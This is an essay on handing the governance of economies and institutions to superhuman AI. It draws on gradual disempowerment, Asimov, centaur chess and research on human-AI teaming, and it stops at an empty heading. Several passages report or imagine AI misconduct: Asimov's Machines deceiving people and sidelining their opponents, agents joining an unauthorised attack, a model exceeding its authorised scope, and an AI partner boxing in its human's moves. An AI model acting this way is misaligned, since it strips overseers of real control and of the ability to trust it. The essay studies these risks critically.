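# Handing the Governance of Economies and Institutions to Superhuman AI, and the Loss of Human Self-Determination

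## What it means to hand over governance

Handing over governance to artificial intelligence (AI) means letting AI systems make the decisions by which a society runs itself, such as how a government spends its money, what a firm produces, and who wins a court case. People could give up these decisions one at a time, without any machine seizing power, because AI systems made them better, faster or more cheaply. Writers on the subject disagree about how far such a transfer would go, whether people could reverse it, and how much they would lose if they lived well but no longer governed themselves.

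A city budget shows the steps clearly. On 20 November 2026 the Seattle City Council passed a two-year budget of $9.1 billion by seven votes to two. KNKX's *Seattle council passes budget after weeks of contentious negotiations* (2026), a local radio station's report, describes how the city reached it. The mayor, Katie Wilson, proposed a lean budget in September. The council then held more than a dozen meetings, one lasting over twelve hours, and considered more than 100 changes. Members restored $7 million for firefighters' overtime and added many other items, including a light-up raccoon sculpture. The mayor complained that the council was paying for ongoing programmes with one-time money. One of the two members who voted no made the same complaint and admitted that she had done it too.

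Suppose Seattle buys an AI system that plans budgets better than the city's best budget staff. At first the system gives *advice*. It forecasts revenue and drafts amendments, and council members debate them much as they do now. After some good years, the council moves to *approval*, where the system writes the whole budget and the council votes yes or no. Later, the council passes an ordinance allowing *autonomous operation*, in which the system moves money between departments every week without asking the council. These are all degrees of *delegation*, which means giving another party the power to make a decision on one's behalf. An *override* occurs when the council replaces the system's decision with its own.

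The system in this story is a *superhuman AI* for budgets, meaning that it makes budget decisions better than the best human experts, though it might be very bad at running a hospital. Even in budgeting, some decisions depend on more than accurate forecasts. A machine could forecast more accurately than a council whether the money will last until 2028. But whether a raccoon in the Ballard district is worth the price depends on what the residents care about, and the machine can get that right only if it has learned their priorities.

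The council never loses a legal power in the story. It keeps *formal control*, the legal or official right to decide, veto or take back a power. But it may have very little *real control*, the practical ability to understand a decision, change it and cope with the consequences of changing it. In November 2026, Seattle had a budget director who could write a memo on how one-time funding was affecting the city's deficit. Ten years into autonomous operation, the city may have let her whole office go. The council could still vote down the machine's budget, but the city would have no budget staff to write another.

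People who still understand an AI's decisions can lose real control over them if overruling the AI would do too much harm. *Gradual disempowerment*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a company board that tries to change course against its AI's advice and sees the share price collapse because the AI had the better strategy. *The AI race has a bigger risk than extinction*, a September 2026 column in The Indian Express, argues that someone who cannot follow a system's reasoning or step in quickly enough may stay legally answerable "while exercising little substantive control". Delegation is *revocable*, in the sense that matters here, only if people can in practice withdraw it without suffering more harm than they can bear.

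Self-government is also easy to confuse with personal autonomy. *Self-government* is a people making its own laws and collective choices, while *personal autonomy* is an individual directing their own life by their own judgment. Residents of the imagined Seattle still choose their work, friends and religion, so their personal autonomy may be intact, but they no longer govern the city. Conversely, a person could vote in every election but give up much of her personal autonomy by letting an AI assistant choose her job, diet and husband.

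### The argument

The worry about a handover rests on five premises.

1. In one field after another, AI systems come to make better decisions than the best people do. The sections on chess and on combined human and machine judgment test this.
2. People and organisations that defer to these systems do better than those that do not. The same two sections test this for single decisions, and the section on markets tests it for firms.
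3. Deference therefore spreads, and moves from advice towards autonomous operation. The sections on markets and on government and law test this.
4. As deference spreads, people lose the ability to decide otherwise, though they may keep the right. The section on dependence tests this.
5. That loss matters even if everyone is well off. The sections on self-government and on comfort without power test this.

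If all five premises are true, a society can lose something important through a series of choices that were each sensible when people made them. But the premises do not follow from one another, and any of them could be false. A machine may beat every person at some task while a person and a machine together beat the machine alone. In that case, the most successful competitors will keep people involved, and full deference will bring no advantage. Even where deference does bring an advantage, a law may prevent it, such as a city charter that requires elected members to write the budget themselves. And a city that delegates everything could still have a budget office write a full budget by hand every few years, so that people keep the ability to decide otherwise. The section on ways to keep decisions in human hands covers what such measures would cost.

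The fifth premise is a moral claim, so experiments can't settle it. Someone who thinks a government's only job is to make people's lives go well can accept the rest of the argument and still conclude that nothing of value has been lost. 80,000 Hours grants that some versions of disempowerment could look like a utopia, with people flourishing under the expert management of benevolent AI systems. It lists, as an objection to its own concern, that such a future might be good, or nearly as good as the alternatives.

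Another objection on its list is that advanced AI would help people through these problems. It might, but a council that asks an AI how to keep control of it is deferring to it again, and the advice protects the council's control only if its members can judge that advice for themselves.

### Takeover, dictatorship and handover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) observe in *Gradual Disempowerment* that current discussions of dangerous AI largely focus on people who misuse it deliberately, and on systems that turn against their makers and act abruptly to gain a decisive advantage. People would resist such a takeover if they could, but in the handover there is no attack and nobody to resist, because the council voted for every step. Kulveit and colleagues gave the name *gradual disempowerment* to the wider, step-by-step loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as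 AI replaces human participation.

A human dictator who rules through AI is a different danger. The AI may do exactly what it is told, but the orders come from one person or a small group. They still have real control, so the remedy would be to take it from them and share it more widely. When governance is handed over to AI, there may be no person to take control from. In the imagined Seattle, for example, the mayor understands the budget no better than the residents do.

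This is why the argument assumes that the AI systems are *aligned*, meaning that they pursue what the people they serve intend. If the worry depended on disobedient systems, engineers could end it by learning to build obedient ones. Assuming alignment shows what would remain of the worry after they succeeded. It also makes the case harder to prove, because it rules out the easy examples of harm, such as a system that lies or steals.

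Today's systems do not yet meet the assumption. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that about 700 OpenAI agents had joined an unauthorised attack on the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

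### Dubarle, Wiener and Asimov

The idea of a governing machine is about as old as the electronic computer. On 22 October 1948, the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener published *Cybernetics*, a book on control and communication in animals and machines. On 28 December, the Dominican friar and logician Dominique Dubarle reviewed it in the Paris newspaper *Le Monde* in an article titled "Vers la machine à gouverner", or "Towards the governing machine". Triclot (2010), in *La machine à gouverner*, notes that this was daring because almost no computers worthy of the name existed anywhere, and certainly none in France.

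Dubarle began with an economic machine that might collect figures on production and the market, combine them with the average psychology of human beings, and work out how the situation was most likely to develop. He then extended the idea to a state apparatus that covered the whole system of political decisions and made up for the obvious shortcomings of politicians. He based his reasoning on game theory, the mathematics of situations in which each player's best choice depends on what the others choose. If public affairs are a game of this kind, a state with such a machine becomes the best-informed player in every part of it, and can leave everyone else a choice of "either immediate ruin, or planned co-operation". The state could do this without outside violence, simply by playing well. This is close to the claim that those who resist better decisions lose.

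Dubarle did not expect the machine soon. People change the rules of the game as they react to its results, so predictions about them are unstable, and he cited the Gallup poll's failure in that year's American presidential election. He thought such a game could be stable only if most players were ignorant enough for skilled players to exploit, or had enough goodwill to leave their decisions to one or a few privileged players. The imagined Seattle relies on goodwill. That gave Dubarle little comfort, because he feared a world state in which the masses' "statistical happiness" required deliberate injustice, which he called "worse than hell for every clear mind". He did not take up the harder case of a machine that governs both well and justly.

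Triclot argues that Dubarle's governing machine, without its nightmarish side, became one of the main ways in which the French understood the computer, as a tool for managing organisations rationally. *Règne machinal* (2021), by Pièces et main d'œuvre, a group that opposes technological control, reprints Dubarle's review and presents the codes that people then had to scan to enter public places as the fulfilment of the nightmare it described.

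Wiener (1950, revised 1954), in *The Human Use of Human Beings: Cybernetics and Society*, quoted Dubarle at length but disagreed about where the danger lay. He feared that some people would use governing machines to tighten their hold on the rest, or that political leaders would govern by techniques as indifferent to human possibility as if a machine had devised them. He did not fear that the machine itself would rule, because it was far too crude to take control of anyone. The machines of his day could not yet take in the vast range of probability in human affairs, and he was careful to write that this weakness protects people "so far".

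A few pages later, Wiener wrote that Americans had plenty of "know-how" but very little "know-what", by which he meant the ability to settle what their purposes should be. He thought they would accept the superior dexterity of machine-made decisions without asking much about the principles behind them. A machine that could not learn would then carry out its orders literally, like the monkey's paw in W. W. Jacobs's story, which grants a father's wish for money through his son's death. If the machine could learn, it would not necessarily decide as its owners would have. Both would now be called failures of alignment, but people could go on accepting decisions without asking about the principles behind them even if the machine never went wrong.

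Wiener added that it makes little difference whether people entrust their decisions to machines of metal or to the "machines of flesh and blood" that are bureaus, armies and corporations. People delegated decisions to such institutions before computers existed, and they often don't understand the work they delegate. Few residents of Seattle, for example, could explain the city's budget. But other people can learn a bureau's work and replace its staff, whereas a superhuman AI by definition does its work better than any person could.

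Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" gave the first full picture of a society after the handover. It appeared in *Astounding Science Fiction* in June 1950 (Inventaire, *The Evitable Conflict*) and closes the collection *I, Robot* (Asimov, 1950). In the story, four robots called Machines run the world economy, one for each region, and a built-in law forbids them to harm human beings. War and famine have ended. Human officials remain in post, and one of them cheerfully calls his job "a sinecure". Another insists that his region could do without its Machine, though perhaps not as well or as quickly, but nobody has tried. No human can check the Machines' workings, because they are the product of ten rounds in which each artificial brain helped to calculate a more complicated one.

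The plot concerns some small errors, such as a canal that is two months late and a surplus of steel. Stephen Byerley, the World Co-ordinator, suspects that members of an anti-Machine society are ignoring the Machines' instructions, and he wants to outlaw it. Susan Calvin, an expert on robot behaviour, tells him that disobedience changes nothing, because the Machines account for an executive's tendency to disobey and adjust their answers so that the result comes out right anyway. She believes the errors are deliberate and serve to ease the Machines' opponents out of positions where they could do damage. People in this world can still override the Machines, but they have almost no real control.

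However, Asimov's Machines are not aligned in the strict sense. They pursue what they judge to be good for humanity and conceal what they are doing, so a reader who is horrified may be reacting to the deceit. The argument here cannot rely on that reaction.

When Byerley protests that mankind has lost its say in its own future, Calvin replies that it never had one, because it was always at the mercy of economic forces, climate and the fortunes of war. This is a strong defence of machine government, but it shows only that mankind's say was incomplete, and an incomplete say can still be worth having. Seattle's council, for example, still decided what to do about a $175 million shortfall it had not chosen.

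AI developers now discuss the question too. In an essay published on X on 22 November 2026, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI" (TheWrap, *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*). Days earlier, a mathematician at Anthropic, a rival company, had claimed to have proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, with help from the company's AI system, Claude. Raj (2026) reported in *Superintelligence is arriving* that mathematicians were still checking the proof. Wang took the claimed proof as a sign that AI would soon vastly outperform the best humans in nearly every field, at a pace people could not understand or monitor.

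He also objected to what he called lazy thinking in the industry, the view that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only problem is how to build it safely. He objects partly because he doubts that humanity could keep control of a system a thousand times smarter than people, which is largely a concern about alignment. He also wants a future in which all humans have "greater agency and empowerment", and even a perfectly safe system could fail to deliver that.

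Wang did not explain how to get there. Common Dreams reported that Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, agreed with the essay's main point but complained that Wang neither committed Meta to slowing down nor asked the government to step in. In a separate post, Wang pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months on safety grounds. In the essay, he called for the whole industry to leave its "default path", but *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI*, in The Free Press Journal, observed that he did not say whether Meta was on it.

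## Chess: what a human adds to a stronger machine

Chess engines (chess-playing programs) have been superhuman for about a generation, so chess is a good place to test the first two premises of the argument. The first premise holds in chess, because the best engines now play far better than any person. The second, that people do better by deferring to the machine, was false in chess for some years after engines overtook the world champion, and then seems to have become true.

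### From Deep Blue to the centaurs

In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in a match. Anicker (2025), in *When machines take over*, a sociological study that draws on 271 hours of chess commentary, explains why people could still be useful to such a machine. Engines of that period combined very fast calculation with rules for judging a position, which programmers wrote with the help of strong players. An engine might examine more than ten million positions on each turn, and a grandmaster about a hundred. But much of what a grandmaster knows is hard to put into words, so nobody could turn it into rules, and the engines planned worse than people even though they calculated better. Kasparov suspected that IBM had let a human player help Deep Blue. He never proved it, but Anicker observes that the accusation was plausible because a person could still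 have improved the machine's play.

Kasparov then promoted "advanced chess", in which each player consults a computer during the game. Players call such a human-computer team a *centaur*. From 2005 to 2008, organisers held "freestyle" tournaments open to people, machines and any combination of the two. Two amateurs with ordinary computers won the 2005 tournament against a field that included grandmasters with computers of their own. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, an online newsletter, their unusual skill at working with the machines made up for their weak chess.

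The amateurs did more than obey a strong engine, or anyone with the same engine could have done as well. *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024) reports that centaurs in these tournaments outperformed both the best humans and the best machines playing alone. The players said they had found things they did better than their program, even though it was already superhuman at chess.

*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, distinguishes *augmentation*, in which a person plays better with the machine than without it, from *synergy*, in which person and machine together play better than either does alone. A beginner who copies Stockfish, one of the strongest engines, plays far better than they would unaided, but there is no synergy, because Stockfish would have done just as well alone. The freestyle centaurs had synergy, and while it lasted, a player who deferred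 completely to the engine was at a disadvantage.

The human contribution did not last. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes an obituary of advanced chess by the writer Gwern Branwen, who argued that a superhuman phase is followed by an "ultrahuman" one, in which no person can improve the machine's results and most would make them worse. Branwen expected chess to reach that phase between 2011 and 2020, and judged that by the end of 2015 the best human-engine teams were mostly drawing with the best engines. Anicker writes that by 2017 a person could only make an engine play worse.

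That same year, the AI company DeepMind introduced AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without human rules for judging positions. In 2019 Leela, an engine with the same design, outperformed the best engine of the older kind, although it calculated far fewer moves. It was better at choosing which moves to calculate, so people lost their advantage in judgment and long-term planning too. In commentary on the 2024 world championship, a former challenger for the title said that ten years earlier, with a laptop and his own knowledge, he would have played a supercomputer without fear. By 2024 he was no longer sure that he could help a supercomputer play better.

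### Correspondence chess

Players' recollections are fairly weak evidence, but correspondence chess provides figures. Its players have days for each move and play from home, where nobody could stop them from using a computer. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) therefore permits engines, which makes nearly every top correspondence player a centaur. If some of these players still add more to the engine's play than others, they should win games.

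Correspondence chess players used to add something to their engines. Marjan Šemrl won the 2009 to 2011 world championship final with six wins and ten draws (ICCF, *World Championship 24 Final*), and Aleksandr Dronov won the 2015 to 2018 final with three wins and thirteen draws (ICCF, *World Championship 29 Final*). In the next decade, wins almost disappeared. Jon Edwards won the 32nd final with only two more wins than losses, and he writes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that one of his wins came from a clerical error.

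The 33rd final ended in August 2025, with ten players sharing the title. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, records that 126 games were draws and that the other ten were wins only because Dronov had died during the tournament. In the next report of the same title, dated 23 August, Tani (2026) wrote that players had finished 54% of the games in the 34th final, all of them draws.

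Draws are almost as common elsewhere in correspondence chess. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, puts them at about 98% of games in many tournaments. He organised a trial of a scoring system in which a player who finishes a drawn game with more material gets three of the four points, and the opponent gets one. The trial began in November 2025. The organisers hoped the system would separate players now that wins are too rare to do so.

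In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Edwards also describes what he used to contribute. In one game he reached a position for which a well-known book recommended castling. Engines of the time also recommended it because it kept White a pawn ahead, but the endgame that followed was a certain draw. Edwards had worked out before the game that an unexpected rook move led to an endgame that White could win. The engines could not calculate that far ahead. In another game, against the reigning Russian correspondence champion, he had prepared a bishop move that a person had thought of and a computer had confirmed. Both people and machines had previously overlooked the move because at first glance it seemed to lose a piece.

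Edwards says the newer engines changed everything. In the 32nd final he tried a plan too long for his opponent's engine to anticipate, shuffling his pieces behind a fixed line of pawns until Black had to weaken his own position. He needed 37 moves to make Black advance one pawn to the square he wanted. The next step would have taken more than fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules allow either player to claim a draw after fifty. He tried something else, and the game was drawn. He thinks slow manoeuvring like this may be the main hope left to human players.

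The draws don't show whether the human players still add anything. A chess game probably ends in a draw if neither side makes a serious mistake, so once both teams are nearly perfect, extra skill no longer wins games. The results would look the same even if both players were occasionally correcting their engines. A proper test would pit Edwards and his engines against the same engines on the same hardware, with a beginner entering the moves, and would probably have to start from unbalanced positions so that better play could affect the result. This literature contains no such experiment. The figures do show that differences between strong centaurs no longer decide games, whereas they did in 2011.

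### What a rating gap implies

Chess players measure strength with the Elo rating system, which converts the difference between two ratings into an expected score. A win is worth one point and a draw half a point. If player A has the rating R_A and player B has the rating R_B, then A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Under the Elo formula, a player rated 750 points below an engine has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(750/400)), which is about 1/76, or 1.3% of the points. Over a hundred games, the player could expect about two or three draws and no wins.

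The gap in this example is realistic. Anicker gives 2882 as the highest rating any person has reached (Magnus Carlsen's peak) and 3642 as Stockfish's estimated rating in April 2025. The difference is 760 points, but the comparison is rough because Carlsen earned his rating against people and Stockfish earned its rating against other engines.

One could conclude from this that human intervention loses games. If the engine chooses better moves than the person does, every override replaces a better move with a worse one, and a player who only wants to win should let the engine operate autonomously.

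The conclusion may be right about chess today, but it does not follow from the rating formula, which covers games in which one player makes all the moves on one side. The formula cannot predict how much worse the machine's side would do if a human replaced four of its forty moves, and the effect is not simply a tenth of the effect of replacing them all. In many positions several moves are equally good, so switching from one to another does no harm, but in others a single mistake loses the game.

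More importantly, the person chooses *when* to override. Suppose a good override raises the chance of winning by two percentage points and a bad one lowers it by four. Overriding then helps on average if the person is right more than two times in three. Even a much weaker player than the engine could meet that standard by overriding only in the rare kind of position that the engine handles badly. This is presumably how the amateurs of 2005 succeeded. As engines improve, such positions become rarer and the gain from correcting one shrinks, but a bad override does as much harm as before. The case against intervening therefore rests on the record of centaurs. Judging by the rating gap alone, one would have wrongly advised against intervening in 2005, when engines were already stronger than people.

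Mixing the two kinds of play has another drawback. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) concludes that the move sequences engines recommend are often beyond what most players can follow, which limits the advice's practical value to them. A player who takes one brilliant move from an engine may be unable to find the next one. Even professionals run into this problem. Anicker quotes a commentator on the 2024 world championship who complained of a terrible "disconnect" between the openings players memorise from a computer and their own understanding of the positions.

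### Is it irresponsible not to consult the machine?

If thousands of lives depended on the result of a chess game, any sensible person would consult an engine rather than rely on a good human player to be careful, since engines are both better at chess and more reliable than people. Anyone who refused out of pride would share the blame for any deaths. By the same argument, if AI systems could catch serious human errors in medicine, economic policy or war, refusing to consult them would come to look just as reckless. People and institutions that refused would also lose influence to those that consulted them.

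Chess commentators felt a mild form of this pressure, though no lives were at stake. At the 2013 world championship, as Anicker recounts, the official commentators worked without engines to give viewers a human perspective. Viewers at home were running engines and could see at once when a distinguished grandmaster had misjudged the position. From 2014 the broadcasts included a bar showing how strongly the engine favours one side. Commentators now look at it before giving an opinion, and quickly back down if the bar moves against them.

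Strictly, the argument supports only taking advice from the machine. Someone can accept that players in the life-or-death game must consult the engine and still want a few strong players in the room to look for errors, just as airlines keep pilots on aircraft that can largely fly themselves. People could also reserve some decisions for themselves, such as what they ultimately value, whom they marry and whether they have children.

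But it is hard to limit the engine to giving advice. Suppose the engine recommends a knight move and the strongest player in the room prefers a rook move, for reasons he finds convincing. If he overrides the engine and loses, he will have to explain to the families why he trusted his own judgment over a machine that plays better than he does. He has no good answer unless he can point to a specific error in the engine's analysis, and with a modern engine he almost never can. A duty to consult a machine therefore becomes close to a duty to obey it wherever people cannot tell good advice from bad.

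The example also assumes that everyone knows the engine is better. Chess players know this from a huge number of games with undisputed results. A government facing a new kind of financial crisis would have no such record, and a machine's advice is likely to be least reliable in unprecedented situations. Refusing to follow an adviser with no record in a field may be cautious rather than reckless. So the strength of the duty to follow a machine's advice in any field depends on how well people can check the machine's past performance there.

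### The Queen's Dilemma

Both arguments so far treat the person's moves as a risk to the result. The Queen's Dilemma is a thought experiment about how a machine partner might respond to that risk. An AI system plays White, and a person and a second AI system play Black together. The person gets a turn only after rolling a six on a die, and may then move only the queen or pass. The AI partner takes all the other turns and can move any piece, including the queen. The die represents the difference in speed between people and machines, which lets a machine act much more often than a person.

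Now suppose the person tells the partner to put winning above everything else. If the partner is a much better player, the person's occasional queen moves are mostly mistakes. The partner can limit the damage by arranging the pieces so that the queen has few squares to move to, or so that it hardly matters where it moves. The person can still make any legal queen move after rolling a six, but this control is now only formal. The partner has removed the person's real control by following its instructions.

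The obvious reply is that the person gave the wrong instructions. Someone who insists on moving the queen evidently wants to play as well as to win, so a partner that served that person would accept a somewhat lower chance of winning to leave them some real moves. If "winning" already included everything the person cares about, including taking part, they would have nothing to regret when the partner pursued it. Boxing in the queen also hurts the pair's chances of winning, because the queen is their strongest piece and White is under no such handicap. Even a partner that aimed only to win might leave it free.

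This reply seems right, though limited. The handover argument assumes aligned systems, and a partner that ignores the person's wish to play is not aligned. So the Queen's Dilemma does not prove that a perfectly aligned system would exclude people.

When a person and a stronger machine play chess as partners, the person's moves matter only if they can change the result. The machine can leave the person such moves only at the risk that the person will lose the game for both of them. People who want this kind of partner would have to specify how many lost games they would accept in exchange for moves that matter. Someone playing for fun might find that easy to decide. A city council would have to decide how much worse a budget it would accept in exchange for writing part of it, and its members would probably disagree. Telling the machine to win is simpler, and it is easier to check whether the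 machine has done so. People who set targets for machines may therefore leave out their own participation without ever deciding that it is worthless.

### Engines that suit a weaker partner

In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) tested how strong chess engines behave when they must share a game with a weak partner. The partner was Maia, an engine trained on human games to play as people do. The researchers mostly used a version trained on the games of players at roughly the 20th percentile on the website Lichess. Their standard strong engine was a small version of Leela, whose rating they estimated at about 3050, still above any human's.

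They used two forms of team chess. In the "stochastic tag team", a coin flip before each move decides whether the strong engine or its weak partner will make it, and the two cannot consult. In "hand and brain", the strong engine names a type of piece, such as a knight, and the weak partner chooses the move. The researchers then built three engines to suit such a partner:

- *Tree* searches ahead using only Maia's own judgments, so its plans reflect what Maia is likely to play.
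- *Expector* looks a move or so ahead and chooses what gives the best average result, given what its weak partner is likely to do.
- *Attuned* is a copy of Leela with extra training on games between teams of Leela and Maia.

Each new engine partnered with Maia and played against a team of Leela and Maia. A score above 50% means the new engine's team won the match.

| Engine | Tag team, against Leela's team | Ordinary chess, alone against Leela |
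|---|---|---|
| Tree | 56.5% | 0.5% |
| Expector | 66.5% | 14.0% |
| Attuned | 55.0% | 12.5% |

All three also beat Leela's team at hand and brain, with Tree doing best at 60%. Tree is a far worse chess player than Leela but a better teammate for Maia. A team with a second Maia in the strong engine's place scored only 7.5% in the tag-team game, so weakness alone does not explain these results.

The researchers measured how much each move reduced the team's chance of winning, in percentage points. In Expector's tag-team games, Leela played more accurately than Expector, losing 1.16 points per move compared with 1.37. But Leela's partner lost 4.21 points per move and Expector's partner lost only 3.37, which more than made up the difference.

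Some of that difference came from Expector leaving its partner in positions that a weak player could handle, but more seems to have come from setting traps for the weak player on the other side. A version of Expector that only set traps scored 62.5%, compared with 57% for one that only helped its partner. If a firm's AI won by exploiting the human staff of its rivals, that would be little reason to keep humans involved.

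The hand-and-brain games offer some encouragement about the Queen's Dilemma. Tree and its partner independently favoured the same move 60% of the time, compared with 44% for Leela and its partner. Tree's partner more often got to play the move it would have chosen anyway, and Tree's team won more. So a machine that aims to win does not always do best by overriding or restricting its partner. However, the rules guaranteed the weak partner its share of the moves, and a machine that could take those moves away might have done better by doing so.

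Because of that guarantee, the experiments only compare ways of working with a weak partner who has to take part. They do not include a comparison with Leela playing every move alone, which would almost certainly have beaten all the mixed teams. The experiments are about getting more out of a team, and they give no evidence of what the review calls synergy.

The weak partners were also programs rather than people. When Hamade and colleagues tested Expector with imitations of 23 individual Lichess players, its median score fell to 53.3%, although it won clearly with 18 of them. An Expector designed for Maia lost, scoring 44%, when its partner was similar to Maia in strength but very different in style. So an engine that suits one person may be a poor partner for another.

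Shoresh studied synergy more directly. He combined Leela and Maia in simulated teams using a "mixture of experts", in which another component decides how much weight to give each player's choice, and found high potential for synergy in principle. Apparently a weaker player's move is sometimes better than a superhuman engine's. It is hard to know when, and it is unclear whether anyone could still judge this reliably with today's best engines.

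### How far chess resembles government

Chess differs from most of what governments and firms do in at least three ways that affect what a person can add to a stronger machine.

Chess players agree on the goal because the rules define checkmate. In the imagined Seattle, the council has to decide what counts as a good budget before anyone can say who writes the best one. A person who overrides the budget system might be right to correct its estimate of what residents want.

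In chess, both players can also see every piece, so a person has no facts that the engine lacks. A council member, by contrast, may know things that nobody has entered into a computer, such as that a neighbourhood association is about to collapse or that a department head is exaggerating. Such knowledge is the most promising source of synergy outside chess, and experiments in medicine and the courts have tested it. The advantage is not permanent, because people could give the machine the same information.

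Finally, a chess game produces a clear result within hours or days. AlphaZero could improve by playing an enormous number of games against itself because the rules determined who won each one. No one can run a city's budget a million times, and when a budget turns out badly, people disagree about why. Machines may therefore take much longer to become superhuman at government than they did at chess, and it may take even longer to prove that they are superhuman.

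The first two differences make it more likely that people will go on adding something. The third is more worrying, because mistakes in government can take longer to discover. A chess player who keeps overriding the engine soon finds out that this loses games, but people in government who wrongly override a good system, or wrongly trust a bad one, may not find out for years. Chess players could see from tournament results that centaurs were going from useful to useless. The same change might happen in a finance ministry without anyone being able to say when.

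### Why people still watch people play

Human chess has flourished since engines became stronger than human players. Anicker describes new tournaments, larger prizes and large online audiences, and FIDE's *Queen's Online Chess Festival 2026 sets new participation record* (2026) is a small sign that interest has held up this year. Engines helped, because the evaluation bar shows even viewers who barely understand the game when a player has blundered.

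In an interview quoted in *Autonomy in chess vs markets* (2024), Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told the technology writer Ben Thompson that computers have been better than people at chess since 1997, yet hardly anyone cares to watch two computers play. He draws a hopeful conclusion from this, expecting people to have little interest in things that involve no humans and AI to remain a tool that people use to do things for one another.

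*Autonomy in chess vs markets* objects that chess is entertainment. Its money comes from spectators, directly or through sponsors, so chess depends on what interests them, and an engine does not displace human players by playing better. The same is true of theatre, live music and sport. Most firms, however, sell things that customers judge by price and quality, and customers seldom know or care who made the decisions several steps back in the supply chain. If a firm without human supervisors can sell the same thing for less, a general fondness for human involvement will not protect competitors that still employ them.

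The objection is convincing. Spectators' interest was also not enough by itself to keep people in charge of the moves. Tournament chess remains a contest between people because organisers enforce a ban on consulting engines. Correspondence chess allows engines, and its world championship has become a long series of draws in which the players' own decisions rarely settle the result. People still enjoy it. By Tani's figures, 221 players entered the 2026 preliminaries, up from 180 a year earlier, although the federation could not find 17 qualified players willing to contest the latest final.

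Even in tournaments that ban engines, where players make every decision, people have given up some authority by letting engines set the standard for judging those decisions afterwards. Anicker notes that websites now grade a game by its "accuracy", meaning how closely the players' moves match the engine's choices. When commentators admire a move that the engine rates poorly, they tend to call it good "practically speaking".

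Neither chess nor the market is a very good model for government. Voters, like chess spectators, can insist that people make the decisions, and a law can enforce that preference as firmly as a tournament bans engines. But voters also have to live with the results, and a mistake in a city budget might close a library, whereas a grandmaster's blunder makes the game more exciting to watch.

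## Human and machine judgment combined outside chess

Since 2020, researchers have published hundreds of experiments in which people and AI systems make the same decisions, separately and together. In most of them, the AI gives advice and a person makes the final decision, much as the amateur centaurs did with their engines. These experiments test the argument's second premise, that people do better by deferring to AI, on diagnoses, bail rulings and other decisions that institutions make every day.

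### The arithmetic of overrides

Suppose a person overrides a machine in a share f of all cases. In those cases the person is right with probability q, and the machine would have been right with probability r. The machine's answer stands in all the other cases, so the overrides change overall accuracy by

f(q − r)

Suppose a machine is right 90% of the time and a person overrides it in 10% of cases. In those cases, the person is right 30% of the time, while the machine would have been right 60% of the time. The overrides change accuracy by 0.10 × (0.30 − 0.60) = −0.03, so it falls from 90% to 87%.

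The formula does not include the person's average ability, so a doctor who is right in only 75% of all cases can still improve on the same machine if she overrides it where she is more accurate. If she overrides it in 5% of cases, and in those cases she is right 80% of the time and the machine only 50%, overall accuracy rises from 90% to 91.5%.

The condition for overriding to help is stricter when there are only two possible answers, such as releasing a defendant or demanding bail. If the person and the machine disagree, exactly one of them is right, so q = 1 − r and the change is f(1 − 2r). Overriding therefore helps only if the machine is wrong in more than half of the cases where the person overrides it. A machine that is right 90% of the time makes ten mistakes in a hundred cases, so a person who overrides it more than twenty times makes the results worse, even if they catch every mistake.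 For a machine that is right 99% of the time, the limit is two overrides in a hundred.

### What happened on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. It reports differences as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64, a medium to large gain), which is augmentation in the terms used for chess. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, a small loss), so they typically did not achieve synergy.

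The average combines two opposite results. Where people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). Where the AI was better, adding a person lowered its performance (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to ignore the AI. In one of the experiments they pooled, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. Since each review was either fake or genuine, the AI must have been right in most cases where people overrode it. When people in the same experiment classified pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone reached 81% and the combination 90%.

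Results also differed by type of task, and the difference was statistically significant. In decision tasks, where people choose from a fixed set of options, combinations of people and AI did worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.27). In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making a picture, they did better (g = 0.19), though with only 34 results the gain could be due to chance. Creative work often includes routine parts that a machine can fill in, whereas in most of the decision experiments the person and the AI each made the whole decision and the person then picked an answer. Governing involves both, since ruling on a benefit claim is a decision task and drafting a new law is largely a creation task.

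Those experiments mostly used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a successor in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI, the kind that produces text and images. AI agents find the studies, read them and extract the numbers. The first release covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Even with these more capable machines, people with AI on average again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35).

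The second figure comes from only 171 results, because few experiments tested the AI alone. It may also slightly understate how well the combinations did by comparison, since the better of two measured scores is more likely to have benefited from luck. The researchers checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process. Still, two sets of studies with almost no overlap indicate that when a machine is already better than the people who check it, as the handover argument assumes, giving those people the final say usually lowers accuracy.

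The new analysis also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. The researchers call this finding exploratory because studies that divide the work may differ in other ways. Still, it suggests that the usual arrangement, having a person review the machine's answer, may be a poor way to combine human and machine judgment.

### Radiologists and chest X-rays

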